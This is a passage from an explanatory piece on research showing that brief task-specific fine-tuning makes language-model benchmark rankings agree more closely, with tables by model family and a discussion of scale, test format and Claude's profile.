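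They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it, so on average two benchmarks ordered 24 per cent of model pairs differently before and 12 per cent after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. An earlier version of the study by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) used fixed fine-tuning settings instead of choosing the best of three learning rates for each model, and reached 0.74, so the result does not depend much on careful tuning.

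The clearest example of a family offset comes from NQ-Open, a test of factual questions with short written answers. Before fine-tuning, all ten Qwen1.5 models ranked between 42nd and 60th out of 61. Even the version with 14 billion parameters ranked below a GPT-2 model with 335 million. After fine-tuning, that Qwen1.5 version ranked 14th, and the ten Qwen1.5 models ranked in order of size. A few rounds of training are unlikely to have added enough facts to the largest model to explain its rise. More likely, many of the answers were already stored in the model, but it did not give them in the form that the test accepts.

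Agreement also rose inside families. Zhang and colleagues reported results for the five families with at least five models:

| Family | Models | Agreement before | Agreement after | First component before | First component after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 69% | 90% |
| Pythia | 8 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 61% | 89% |
| Qwen | 26 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 74% | 93% |
| Gemma | 8 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 58% | 92% |
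| Yi | 7 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 48% | 67% |
| All models | 61 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 70% | 86% |

They describe the matrix after fine-tuning as essentially rank one, meaning that each model's scores are close to a fixed pattern multiplied by a single number. If the match were exact, every family would have the same profile and differ only in level. In four of the five families, the first component's share of the variance is higher than in the pooled data, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences between families may account for some of the remaining variance in the pooled data. The comparison is rough because the share also depends on how widely model sizes vary within a family. In addition, a family of eight models can have at most seven components, which by itself raises the first component's share.

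### Equal preparation and equal size

Differences in how developers prepare their models don't explain all of the improvement in agreement between benchmarks. The eight Pythia models differ in size but trained on the same text, so they had the same exposure to test-like data. Yet agreement between their benchmarks rose from 0.25 before fine-tuning to 0.88 after it. The most likely reason is that many of the untuned models scored close to chance, as they do on MMLU. Fine-tuning would have lifted their scores above chance and made the differences between sizes visible.

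Familiarity with the format explains another part of the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues showed the untuned models five solved examples in each prompt, average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.61, more than a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. Examples in a prompt do not change a model's parameters, so this part of the disagreement probably reflects whether a model recognised what the test required. Noise from small test sets was not the main cause, because fine-tuning also raised agreement from 0.51 to 0.80 on benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions.

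The single remaining factor mostly reflects scale. The sample runs from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and values on the first component rise with pretraining compute. Among models of similar size, agreement after fine-tuning is much lower, at 0.28 for those with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 0.43 for those with 9 to 10 billion. At 0.28, two benchmarks rank 36 per cent of model pairs in opposite orders. Agreement is also only 0.30 for the Yi models, whose training compute varies by less than a factor of two. Noise matters more when models differ less, so these figures do not prove that the models have distinct profiles. But they show that a nearly rank-one matrix across a wide range of sizes gives little help in choosing between two models of the same size.

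Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning did not simply create the agreement. They measured how well the untuned base models predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. The ranking on this test agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at 0.78, compared with only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. Fine-tuning therefore seems to bring out something already present in the base models, but larger models also predict text better, so scale may again explain the agreement.

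The choice of benchmarks slightly favours the method. Zhang and colleagues excluded five benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models did not improve on them with fine-tuning. They excluded another, a version of the paraphrase test PAWS, because its ranking correlated negatively with 23 of the 24 others, which they attribute to an unusual prompt. Both decisions are understandable, but an analyst studying how general a factor is should also report results with the six excluded benchmarks added back.

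Before fine-tuning, model rankings on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K agreed less with rankings on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test (0.55), than with rankings on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another (0.65). If developers had mainly pursued different abilities, the two mathematics tests should have agreed more closely. The rankings therefore depended on more than the subject, as expected if preparation for particular formats mattered. After fine-tuning, MathQA became GSM8K's closest match, at 0.84. This is only one pair of tests, but it suggests that equal preparation can make differences in mathematical ability easier to see.

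Fine-tuning can also erase real differences. If one developer has trained its model extensively on mathematics and another has not, fine-tuning both models on thousands of mathematics problems may close much of the gap, even though the first was better at mathematics when it was released. A score after fine-tuning measures what Zhang and colleagues call potential, and they recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use. Most people use models without fine-tuning them, so the original profile is the one that matters to them, whatever caused it.

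The nearly rank-one matrix is also weaker evidence for a deep general factor than it may seem. If the general factor is contingent, each ability needs its own training data, and Zhang and colleagues supplied that data for every benchmark. Larger models would learn more from each dataset, so scores would correlate across benchmarks even if learning one task did not help with another. The experiment shows that, after task-specific training, the performance of models in this sample differs mostly along one dimension. Testing the deep account would require training models on one benchmark and measuring the change in their scores on the other 23.

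Preparation therefore explains much of the disagreement among small open models on short, mostly multiple-choice tests. It is less clear whether preparation explains Claude's profile. Many commercial developers do not make fine-tuning easy, and many newer benchmarks have no training data. Operating a computer through hundreds of steps also depends on planning and recovering from mistakes, and brief fine-tuning may not equalise models' abilities in these areas.

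For such models, new tests can partly replace fine-tuning. If Claude's advantage in software engineering comes from preparation for particular benchmarks, it should shrink on tests that were released after its training and use an unfamiliar format, whereas an advantage from broader ability should carry over. Claude's lead across several generations fits broader ability somewhat better, but Anthropic could also have prepared each generation for the same kinds of test.
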